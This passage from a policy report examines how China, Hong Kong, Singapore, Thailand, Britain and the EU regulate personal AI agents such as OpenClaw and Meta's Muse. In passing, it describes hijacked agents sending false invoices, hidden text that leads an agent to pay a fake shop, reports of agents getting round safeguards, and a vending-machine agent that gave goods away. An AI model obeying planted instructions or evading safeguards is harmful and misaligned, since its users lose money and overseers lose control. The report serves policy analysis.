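The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in which class. The freelance designer might have to choose new passwords herself and authorise payments, while the agent sorts invoices without asking. But a developer could let the agent make payments by itself without clearly contradicting the text. The best guide to classifying a decision is the user's right to the final say. She can't exercise that right after an email has gone out or money has left her account, so she has the final say over an irreversible action only if the agent asks first. On that reading, item 6 calls for approval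 before payments and permanent deletions, much as Singapore recommends. A developer could reply that a user who sets a daily spending cap has already authorised payments within it, and the text doesn't settle whether that is enough.

Item 11 sets the level of supervision by field. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit. They also apply measures such as testing, recall, and filing, in which a company registers its product with the authorities. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance and report information, and platforms and industry associations do most of the supervising.

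This division suits an agent with one job, such as approving loans (finance) or making slides (office work). But a personal agent does whatever its user asks. The designer's agent does office work when it drafts a letter and something closer to finance when it pays a bill. Item 22 lists online shopping and bill payment among the uses to promote. If regulators classify a product by its main use, an agent with access to a bank account could avoid outside testing. Classifying it by the most dangerous thing it has permission to do would be safer.

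### Which parts bind anyone?

Very little in the Opinions binds companies directly. They set no penalties and no date of effect, and many items are worded only as "explore", "encourage" or "guide". The state news agency Xinhua calls the Opinions guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster lists them as a policy framework. They do direct officials, who now have to write the detailed rules. Even in sensitive sectors, officials are to apply filing, testing and recall "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a company's duty would come from one of those.

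Companies still have to obey existing laws, and the law firm Reed Smith warns multinationals that using agents in China can expose them to liability under several. More laws may follow. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

The Interim Measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, a date that some accounts mistakenly give for the Opinions, which are separate. Chen (2026) explains in *Are we human?* that the Measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude workplace assistants and customer service bots that don't offer such interaction, so they don't apply to an ordinary email agent. The confusion is understandable because two of China's most popular AI apps, ByteDance's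 Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew what they called agents as the date approached, though many of these were chatbots with a fixed character, such as a tutor or a companion.

### Identity codes and industry pacts

On 26 June, China's market regulator released its first national standard for connecting agents to one another. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims at a single identity system for all agents. If a designer's agent ordered business cards from a print shop's agent, the shop could in principle look up which agent placed the order and who was responsible for it.

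A hijacked agent keeps its code and its passwords, so a code does not show that the agent is doing what its user wants. The code is most useful afterwards, when someone has to trace a false invoice to its source. It could also let the authorities trace people's ordinary errands, so it matters a great deal who may look codes up. China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, and Cao calls this one a guideline. It could still become hard to avoid if large shops and payment services refused agents without a code.

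Companies have also made their own promises. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact, joined by Baidu and other internet companies, on protecting personal information in agents (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). Twenty organisations launched a broader pact on 4 November. CAICT led the group, and 凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and the security company Qi An Xin among the other founders. It describes the pact as a way to carry out the Opinions' call for industry self-discipline.

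ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the pact's eight measures. Four concern trust, security, governance and user protection. The other four are about growth, and cover connecting agents, making them compatible, spreading them through industry and widening access to the technology.

The founders could do a lot to improve security because they make many of the phones, payment apps and cloud services that agents use. Xiaomi, for instance, could stop agents from reading message notifications on its phones unless the owner agreed. But the founders' promise to improve security sets no minimum standard, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. They say they will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but this would mean little unless they published figures such as how many days each company takes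 to fix a serious flaw.

Item 14 of the Opinions suggests voluntary credit ratings that would be lower for companies that conceal defects. The ratings would give companies some reason to follow the pacts, although a company that expected a bad rating could decline to be rated.

### Hong Kong, Singapore and Thailand

On 16 March, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026) issued an alert telling organisations and the public to understand the risks to personal data before using OpenClaw or similar agents. The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the city's government also told its departments not to install the software. Within a week, Hong Kong had thus combined a public warning with a ban for officials, as Beijing had.

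Singapore put more effort into explaining how to use OpenClaw safely. On 28 May, its cyber security agency (CSA) published *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which credits agents with "real productivity benefits" and directs readers to IMDA's detailed case study. The case study is much more useful than a general warning to someone who has already decided to install OpenClaw. But it came out in mid-May, about two months after Hong Kong's alert and well after the rush to install. The best approach is probably to issue a short warning at once, then a manual as soon as someone has tested the advice.

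Hong Kong eventually did both. On 25 August, the commissioner published guidance with nine recommendations and a checklist that runs from choosing an agent to uninstalling it. Uninstalling deserves its own stage because deleting the program does not cancel the keys it held or disconnect it from the user's accounts. Less helpfully, the checklist tells users not to choose an agent that poses significant and unreasonable security risks (PCPD), but many users cannot recognise one.

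According to Reed Smith's *Hong Kong’s new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy*, the guidance is not binding, but Hong Kong's privacy law still applies to anyone who handles personal data through an agent. The commissioner referred to a guide published in July by mainland China's cybersecurity standards committee when drawing up the checklist.

Thailand's national cyber emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned about OpenClaw before any of these authorities issued their March alerts. Its *OpenClaw* (2026) described the software's risks on 25 February, and on 16 March its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) passed on CNCERT's alert. The page counters show 2,292 and 392 views. Those are very small audiences for software that had over 200,000 stars on GitHub, though news reports will have carried the warnings further.

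The law professor Larry Catá Backer has compared China's Opinions with twelve other documents on agents, including Singapore's framework. In the abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), he argues that words such as "oversight" and "accountability" hide different purposes, such as modernisation under the party-state in China and markets that people can trust in Singapore. He also suggests that the working texts may differ less than the rhetoric around them.

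That suggestion seems right for OpenClaw. An owner who followed the official advice in Shenzhen, Hong Kong or Singapore would end up with much the same setup: a separate machine, few permissions and no sensitive data. In all three places, there would usually be no penalty for ignoring the advice.

### Stopping software that people have already copied

A government that decided OpenClaw was too dangerous to leave running would need someone able to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, the Israeli law professor Perez (2026) argues that the law is badly prepared for this because lawmakers think of stopping as a button. Perez instead treats it as an institution, which requires someone with the technical means to stop the system, the authority to do it, evidence that justifies it, and a way to make others listen to what they know.

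Even a real stop button doesn't guarantee that someone will press it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it, although the button was marked and anyone could have pressed it.

Stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has hijacked the designer's copy of OpenClaw and is using it to send false invoices. If the model's provider cuts her off, the agent can't plan anything new, but a script it has already scheduled may keep sending invoices. If her email provider suspends her account, the agent can still make payments. If she turns off her computer, a second agent that the first one started on a rented server will keep running.

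Each measure open to a government has a gap of this kind:

| Measure | Who has to act | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on office devices | Employers | Private computers, including those people use for work |
| Removal from app stores and code sites | The store or site | Copies already downloaded, and copies on other sites |
| Order to cloud hosts | Cloud companies the government can reach | Home computers and foreign servers |
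| Order to model providers | The companies that run the models | Agents that switch to another model or run one locally |
| Recall | The developer, then every owner | Copies whose owners do nothing |
| Court order | The people or companies it names | Nearly everyone else's copies |

Banning OpenClaw on office devices is the narrowest measure, but it probably gives the most protection for the effort. An employer controls its own computers and can check them, and the ban protects the places where a break-in would do the most harm.

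Pressure on app stores would achieve much less, because people can install OpenClaw without one. Removing the code from GitHub would make it harder to find, but a similar attempt in 2000 had limited effect. An American court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The magazine had to obey, but the program remained easy to find on other sites. Stores have more influence over packaged products, such as the agents that Chinese companies have built on OpenClaw. A skill marketplace can also protect future users by removing a malicious skill, even if it can't delete copies people already have.

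Cloud hosts are more promising because a host can see which of its machines strangers can reach, give every new customer safer default settings, and disconnect a hijacked machine within minutes. Tencent, for example, supports OpenClaw on its Lighthouse cloud service. China's March guidelines were therefore right to address cloud companies directly. But strict rules could push people to run the agent at home, where nobody can help them, or make hosts inspect their customers' private files.

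Recalling a hosted system is quite different from recalling a copied one. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. The withdrawal was effective, but it also cut off many people whom the order didn't concern.

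Recalling OpenClaw would mean asking each owner to install an update. Weeks after one of its worst flaws in January, most owners of exposed copies still had not updated. Compulsory automatic updates would fix that, but whoever controlled them, including a successful attacker, would control every user's agent.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, generally binds only the parties it names and people who knowingly help them. A court with authority over Steinberger could order him to stop distributing OpenClaw or to release a fix, but he cannot switch off other people's copies.

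Courts have occasionally gone further, as in 2021, when an American court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners first. Investigators could perhaps do the same to an exposed copy of OpenClaw that an attacker was controlling. Deleting a working agent that its owner had chosen to run would be far more intrusive and much harder to justify. A milder step would be to have internet providers tell customers when strangers can reach their agents.

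Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models sorted about 1,400 incidents, of which he kept 1,213, and in about 80% nobody had stopped the system. Some harm is over before anyone can react, so not all of these incidents were preventable. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system, and less often the legal authority.

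If that is also true of OpenClaw, new court powers would help less than a reliable stop control built into the software before people copy it. Perez would require a working way to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it, and would give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. But only seven of the 40 AI governance documents he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers when a system may start again.

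According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts are less worried because they expect shutdown mechanisms and limits on computing power, spending and access to keep agents under control. This is plausible for an agent in a bank's data centre, but on a private computer most of those limits exist only if the owner sets them up.

### Did the measures change use or harm?

China's enthusiasm for agents continued after the warnings. In late November, The Express Tribune's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), a story from the state agency Xinhua, credited OpenClaw with fuelling a boom in workplace agents. State media have a reason to report success. Even so, the boom does not show that the March measures failed, because the government wanted wide adoption and the measures were meant to make use safer and keep OpenClaw out of sensitive places.

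Some companies were cautious on their own initiative, which makes it harder to tell what effect the official warnings had. The chairman of the carmaker Chery told Bloomberg that he had asked his staff not to install OpenClaw until they had completed a training programme.

The number of copies exposed to the internet worldwide more than doubled between January and October. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether China's measures worked, because the figure covers every country and the number of users was also changing. A better test would compare exposed copies inside and outside China. If, hypothetically, the share running a version with a known serious flaw fell from 60% to 35% in China between early March and May, and from 60% to 50% elsewhere, the Chinese measures might account for about 15 points of the 25-point drop in China. Measuring harm would require counts of break-ins,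 which CNCERT is better placed to collect than outside researchers.

Companies' behaviour changed most clearly just before the binding rules on humanlike AI took effect. Doubao told its users that its agents would go offline on 15 July, and Qwen withdrew its own between 10 and 15 July. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", but the timing makes the rules the most likely cause. Both apps also removed agents that users had built for particular tasks, though the rules would probably have exempted some of them. Qwen's users lost access to their old conversations with these agents.

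## Can consumer, privacy and financial law govern personal agents?

The company that runs a hosted personal agent must already obey ordinary laws on consumers, personal data and payments. Britain is a good place to test whether those laws are enough, because it has no general AI law and Meta launched Muse there on 24 November 2026. Four regulators share enforcement. The ICO enforces data protection law, which covers how organisations use information about people. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acts against misleading sales claims and unfair contract terms. The FCA authorises and supervises financial firms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety duties on search services and on sites where users share content.

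A single agent can concern all four regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cites a shop's AI assistant, an example from a paper the regulators published in March. The assistant might store customers' purchase histories (ICO), tell them which product is cheapest (CMA), take their payments (FCA) and search other websites that carry scams (Ofcom). The regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no enforcement powers of its own.

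### What the regulators told developers

The CMA gave practical advice first. It published guidance on AI agents and consumer law on 9 March, along with a policy paper, according to the law firm TLT. Reed Smith summarises the guidance as advising businesses that let an agent handle prices or refunds to have people review its work regularly and to correct the agent promptly when it breaks the rules.

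On 8 October, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Google, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, explains that these commitments cover clearer information about training data and better ways for people to exercise their rights, so they have little to do with how agents behave. But the ICO had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

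The ICO then asked companies for evidence about agents by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its six themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The answers will contribute to a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the questions cover how companies keep one session's data out of another, whether anyone could alter a log unnoticed, and how to identify an agent. The questions are well chosen because separate sessions and reliable logs both help protect against planted instructions. But Meta launched Muse in Britain four days after the deadline, so any code based on the answers will come well after the product.

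On 30 October, the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what the regulators expect of companies (DRCF, 2026). They complained that, although some companies had contacted them early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

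The regulators warn that a mistake can do more damage when an agent acts alone, and that customers know far less than the supplier about how an agent can fail. They are also concerned that agents can move money or arrange borrowing very fast, and that people may lose track of their legal protections when the same agent switches between ordinary information and something like financial advice.

Before a launch, the regulators expect a supplier to:

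- talk to each relevant regulator early and openly
- build privacy into the product, and let people understand and control how it uses their data
- find out whether anything the agent does needs the FCA's authorisation
- explain the agent's risks and limits, both at sign-up and during use
- make it easy to change what the agent can access and how much it does alone
- write terms that match the advertising and hold no surprises about who is responsible for mistakes.

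A supplier could do everything on this list and still release an unreliable agent. Neither the CMA's nor the ICO's statement on Muse sets a measurable standard, such as a maximum rate of unwanted purchases.

### Muse's first day in Britain

Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch. After discussions with the regulator, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer (CMA, 2026). Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out that the CMA did not specify which clauses had changed or formally approve Muse. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta corrected something serious, such as a clause that blamed users for every mistake, or only improved the wording.

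Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes everyone who writes to a Muse user, and those people never agreed to Meta's terms. Meta also committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which is supposed to let the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. The ICO's statement doesn't specify what Meta will report or how often.

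The FCA published its expectations the same day without naming Meta. It warned that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). An agent that does none of these at first may start later, and the FCA plans to keep assessing agents as they change.

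The need for authorisation seems to have limited what Muse can do in Britain. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the British version cannot yet read bank statements or see balances, investments or mortgage details. Meta said it would connect Muse to British banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. Without that access, Muse is much less likely to show one person's bank balance to another, as it may have done to a Meta employee.

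Most of what the regulators obtained from Meta was voluntary, although they have strong powers in reserve:

| Regulator | What it has requested or obtained | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Meta's voluntary reports on Muse | Information, changes to how Muse uses personal data or an end to that use, and a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| CMA | Fairer terms and further talks | Information, an end to misleading claims and unfair terms, compensation for customers, and a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
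| FCA | Early contact, and an assessment by each company of whether it needs authorisation | An end to unauthorised financial services, through a court if necessary, and criminal prosecution |
| Ofcom | Early contact, through the joint letter | Safety measures on services that the Online Safety Act covers, and a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fines would be roughly $20 billion from the CMA and $8 billion from the ICO. Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum, but these sums are thousands of times the $1 million that California can seek for an unreported incident. The large penalties help explain why Meta would volunteer reports and rewrite its terms.

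A voluntary scheme can work faster than a formal investigation, and the ICO may learn through it about problems it would not have known to ask about. But Meta can probably decide what to leave out, and the ICO could demand the missing information only if it realised something was missing.

### A charger for the wrong bicycle

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her agent to buy a charger for her electric bicycle for no more than £60. The agent misreads the model number on an old receipt, ignores the limit and pays £190 for a charger that doesn't fit. Four areas of law affect who has to pay.

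Her easiest remedy is against the shop, under consumer law. She is probably bound by the order, because English law treats software as a tool and the shop received a normal order from her account. But a person who buys goods online can usually cancel for any reason within 14 days of delivery. If she noticed the mistake in time, she would get the £190 back and lose at most the return postage. This right to cancel doesn't cover most plane tickets, hotel bookings for particular dates or goods made to order, so the same mistake with a flight could cost her the full fare.

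If she misses the deadline, she could claim against the company that supplies the agent, because a business that sells a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill. Nobody yet knows what that standard requires of a language model, since even a well-made one sometimes makes mistakes. The better argument is that the company was careless to rely on the model to keep to a spending limit that ordinary software could have enforced. The claim is weaker if she uses the agent for free, as people can with Muse, because British rights over digital products mostly depend on payment. EU consumer law gives similar rights to many people who supply personal data instead of money.

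Her case could be stronger if the company had advertised that the agent always asks before it buys. That promise would have been false, and the CMA could act on it. The CMA might also act if the agent chose the £190 charger because of an undisclosed deal with the shop. Radar Digital reports that Muse launched in Britain with commercial partners including Currys, Argos and Sainsbury's. A partnership can help shoppers, for example by letting Muse repeat an old order, but they need to know if it also affects which product the agent picks.

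Under payment law, her right to a refund depends on whether she authorised the payment. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, but it need not refund an authorised one just because the customer regrets it. If she had set the £60 limit with her bank or payment service, she could argue strongly that a payment of £190 was unauthorised. If the limit existed only in her message to the agent, the bank never saw it and could say that she had authorised the agent to pay. If she had given the agent her banking password, the bank might also argue that she was grossly negligent. An enforced spending cap can therefore prevent a loss and make it easier to recover the money.

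The FCA has raised this problem but not settled it. Albu reports that the regulator wants financial firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and whether to accept any payments that an agent orders. Banks must also follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank could reasonably respond by refusing agents' payments above a small amount until liability is clearer, though its customers could then do less with their agents.

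Data protection law may be most useful for finding out what happened. The company behind a hosted agent is normally a controller, but the woman normally isn't, because the law exempts purely personal activities. She can demand a copy of her data from the company, including any record of how the agent used the receipt. In its work on agents, the ICO stresses that it is "essential to identify one or more data controllers", which becomes harder when her agent passes the task to another company's agent. Inside Privacy notes that agents may communicate in ways people cannot directly observe, but that organisations must still explain how they use personal data. She could claim compensation only if the company broke data protection law, and the agent buying the wrong charger doesn't by itself prove that it did.

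The answer also changes with the cause of the mistake:

| Why the wrong charger arrived | Who probably bears the cost | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the receipt | She does, unless she returns it in time or shows that the supplier was careless | How reliable a careful supplier's agent has to be |
| The shop described the charger wrongly | The shop | Very little, because the goods don't match their description |
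| Hidden text made the agent send a bank transfer to a fake shop | Possibly her bank | Whether tricking her agent counts as tricking her |
| She gave the agent the wrong model number | She does, unless she returns it in time | Whether the agent should have noticed |

The fake shop is the most worrying case. British banks must reimburse many victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000, but those rules were written for cases where a criminal deceives a person. Here the customer wasn't deceived, because only her agent read the hidden text. If the transfer counts as authorised but the scam rules don't apply, she could be worse off than someone who fell for the scam herself. Regulators could fix this fairly easily by treating deception of a customer's agent as deception of the customer.

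### When bad software starts a fire

Product liability matters if the mistake does more than waste money. Suppose the charger has the wrong voltage, the woman plugs it in, and the battery burns her kitchen. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is liable if it causes injury or more than £275 of damage to private property, even if nobody was careless. But the charger was not defective, since it would have worked safely with the right bicycle. Any defect was in the agent, and because the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, it is doubtful whether it covers software that people use over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, announced a review of the Act in 2025.

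The EU has removed that doubt with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's own servers. The directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. While a company still controls the software, it can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by its failure to provide a security update. This suits agents, because their suppliers may replace the model every few weeks.

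In the EU, the woman could therefore claim compensation for the fire from the agent's supplier. She would have to show that the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect and that this caused the damage. The supplier might argue that she should have checked the voltage, and a court could reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. Under the directive, courts can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

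She could not use the directive to recover the price of the charger. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, potentially including destroyed family photos, but not purely financial losses such as an emptied bank account. This fits personal agents poorly, because they are more likely to misspend money than to cause physical damage. A leak of private messages doesn't trigger liability either, unless it causes harm the directive covers, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

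The directive also exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who gave away an agent like OpenClaw would probably be exempt, but a company that built OpenClaw into a product and sold it could be liable for a defect in the free code. This division is sensible, because the company earns money from the product and can test it or buy insurance. But it leaves someone who installs the free version with nobody to claim against.

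### The American investigation

The United States also relies largely on general consumer law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

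The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives people if, for example, it promises that its agent will ask before spending money, but the agent often doesn't. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The unfairness test resembles Judge Hand's test, but it also depends on whether users could have protected themselves. A company might argue that users could have turned on a setting that requires approval for every purchase, but that argument would be weak if the setting was hard to find or most people had stopped reading the requests.

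The FTC's demands are compulsory, unlike Meta's reports to the ICO, because a court can enforce them. Its powers to punish are weaker than the CMA's in one respect, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek a fine only if the company then breaks it. These orders can still be powerful. Facebook (now Meta) agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order, and the settlement required it to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch.

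So far the investigation has produced demands for information but no finding that either company broke the law. It could still affect future releases. Axios reports that Anthropic expects it may face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

### Is existing law enough?

The British experience with Muse only partly supports the objection that existing law mostly acts after people have been harmed. The FCA's rules probably prevented Muse from accessing people's bank accounts, and the CMA got Meta to change its terms before any British customer had agreed to them. Data protection law can also require a company to assess privacy risks before it uses people's data.

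These advance checks don't cover the most basic question about an agent, which is how often it does the wrong thing. Meta did not need a British regulator's approval for Muse's error rate or its resistance to prompt injection. A company that expects a fine if its agent harms people has a reason to test it well, but little reason to look for a rare flaw that might never appear before the product changes. A fine also doesn't undo the harm, although the CMA can order compensation. If one fault cost 50,000 people £190 each, they would lose £9.5 million in total, but hardly any of them would sue.

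The regulators plan to watch agents closely after launch and step in early. The CMA intends to review how Muse works in practice, and the regulators have set up a shared online form where people can report problems with any agent. The form is cheap and useful, but it will mostly collect mistakes that people notice, such as an unwanted charger. The ICO could partly fill this gap by using the voluntary scheme to ask Meta for the results of tests and log reviews as well as users' complaints.

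Regulators also warn consumers directly. The CMA suggests that people start slowly and check their settings regularly, and the FCA tells them to find out which protections apply if something goes wrong, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). This is good advice for individuals, but it is a less fair way to divide responsibility, because the lawyers who write these rules would struggle to say which protections apply to the fake shop.

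The other objection is that each regulator sees only part of the product. In the charger example, the ICO could examine how the agent used the receipt, the CMA could examine what the company had promised, and the FCA could examine how the money moved. Ofcom might examine how the agent found the shop. None of them is responsible for deciding whether the agent as a whole is reliable enough to be on sale. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming platform, and notes that the effect of any intervention would depend on how well the four regulators coordinate. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* goes further, arguing that agents expose gaps that sector-based regulation was not designed to address.

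The regulators reply that they can coordinate through the DRCF. They did so fairly well with only weeks of notice before the launch, producing a joint statement, a joint letter and a shared form. The CMA thinks that sweeping new rules could be "heavy-handed", as the law firm Bristows reports, and that reliable agents that follow existing law would help Britain lead in the technology. Relying on existing law also saves time, because Parliament could take years to pass a new one, and the products will have changed by then.

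But the letter's complaint about companies suggests that coordination has limits. A developer that talks to the CMA may not think to contact the ICO, and the DRCF cannot make it do so. Requiring companies to notify all four regulators at once, perhaps two months before launch, would be a small change that would help a lot.

Regulators may not fully agree that current rules are enough. In July, the FCA called for tougher AI rules as agents spread through banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and told firms that agents need clear limits. These examples are more useful to banks already regulated by the FCA than to technology companies that think its rules don't apply to them.

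Some uses of agents fall largely outside the four regulators' concerns. Loosemore criticises the British government for having no published position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. If an agent applied for the wrong welfare benefit, the applicant could lose money or be accused of fraud, and she could not cancel the decision within 14 days as she might cancel a purchase. The department that runs the service would have to decide how to recognise agents and correct their mistakes.

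Existing law also suits Muse far better than it suits OpenClaw. If the woman's own copy of OpenClaw had bought the charger, she could still return it to the shop, and her bank would face the same questions about authorisation. But there would be no supplier whose terms the CMA could improve, no company reporting to the ICO, and probably nobody for her to sue over the fire.

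## Do AI-specific laws reach agents or only the models inside them?

Britain relies on general laws, but the European Union and several American states have passed laws specifically about AI. Most of these laws apply to a product because of the model inside it, the size of the company that made the model, or the use the company declares. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its permissions and the people it deals with.

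*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine business. After some improvements, the system did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But when the same system served different customers at The Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Laws that classify models usually do so by the computing power used in training, as a rough proxy for what the model can do. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need

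6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest duties on models, but only about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. That compute is the same whether the model drafts the freelance designer's emails or can empty her bank account. A model a tenth of the size, trained on the same text, would fall below both thresholds and could still pay a false invoice if it had a payment tool.

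Three products show how much this matters: Meta's Muse, a home copy of OpenClaw running on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and an agent that a bank uses internally.

### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act doesn't define agents as a separate category because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. An agent usually involves both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the system and the model, and a different company may be responsible for each.

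The first set of duties concerns the model, whose provider must document it and give information to companies that build on it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates the model as posing a "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers the model creates. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it. That brings the law closer to agents, but the Commission is still judging what the model can do rather than what a particular agent is permitted to do.

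According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers that follow the voluntary code of practice for these models must test a model as part of an agent that uses tools over many steps. They must examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or not release it. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a test for premature release. But it covers dangers that could spread across the market, so a provider could follow the code without measuring how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong item.

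The second set of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and access to credit. Email, shopping and ordinary payments are not on the list. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show before sale that the system is suitably accurate, robust and secure.

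### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the new timetable, which the EU adopted in June and brought into force on 27 July:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and other prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
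| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the EU's AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The company behind an agent therefore has fairly light duties for now. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the disclosure rule does apply to agents, which the Commission's guidance names as an example. If an agent haggles with a buyer in an online marketplace, the buyer should know that the agent is software, but the rule wouldn't stop the agent from giving out its user's address.

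The delay also gives developers a reason to release early. Cooley notes that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company that sells lifts or toys can tell when it has redesigned one, but an agent's developer may replace the model every few weeks and add a tool in between, and could argue that no single change was significant. Nannini and colleagues regard the boundary between minor and significant changes as one of the hardest problems for agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

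### Muse, OpenClaw and a bank's agent

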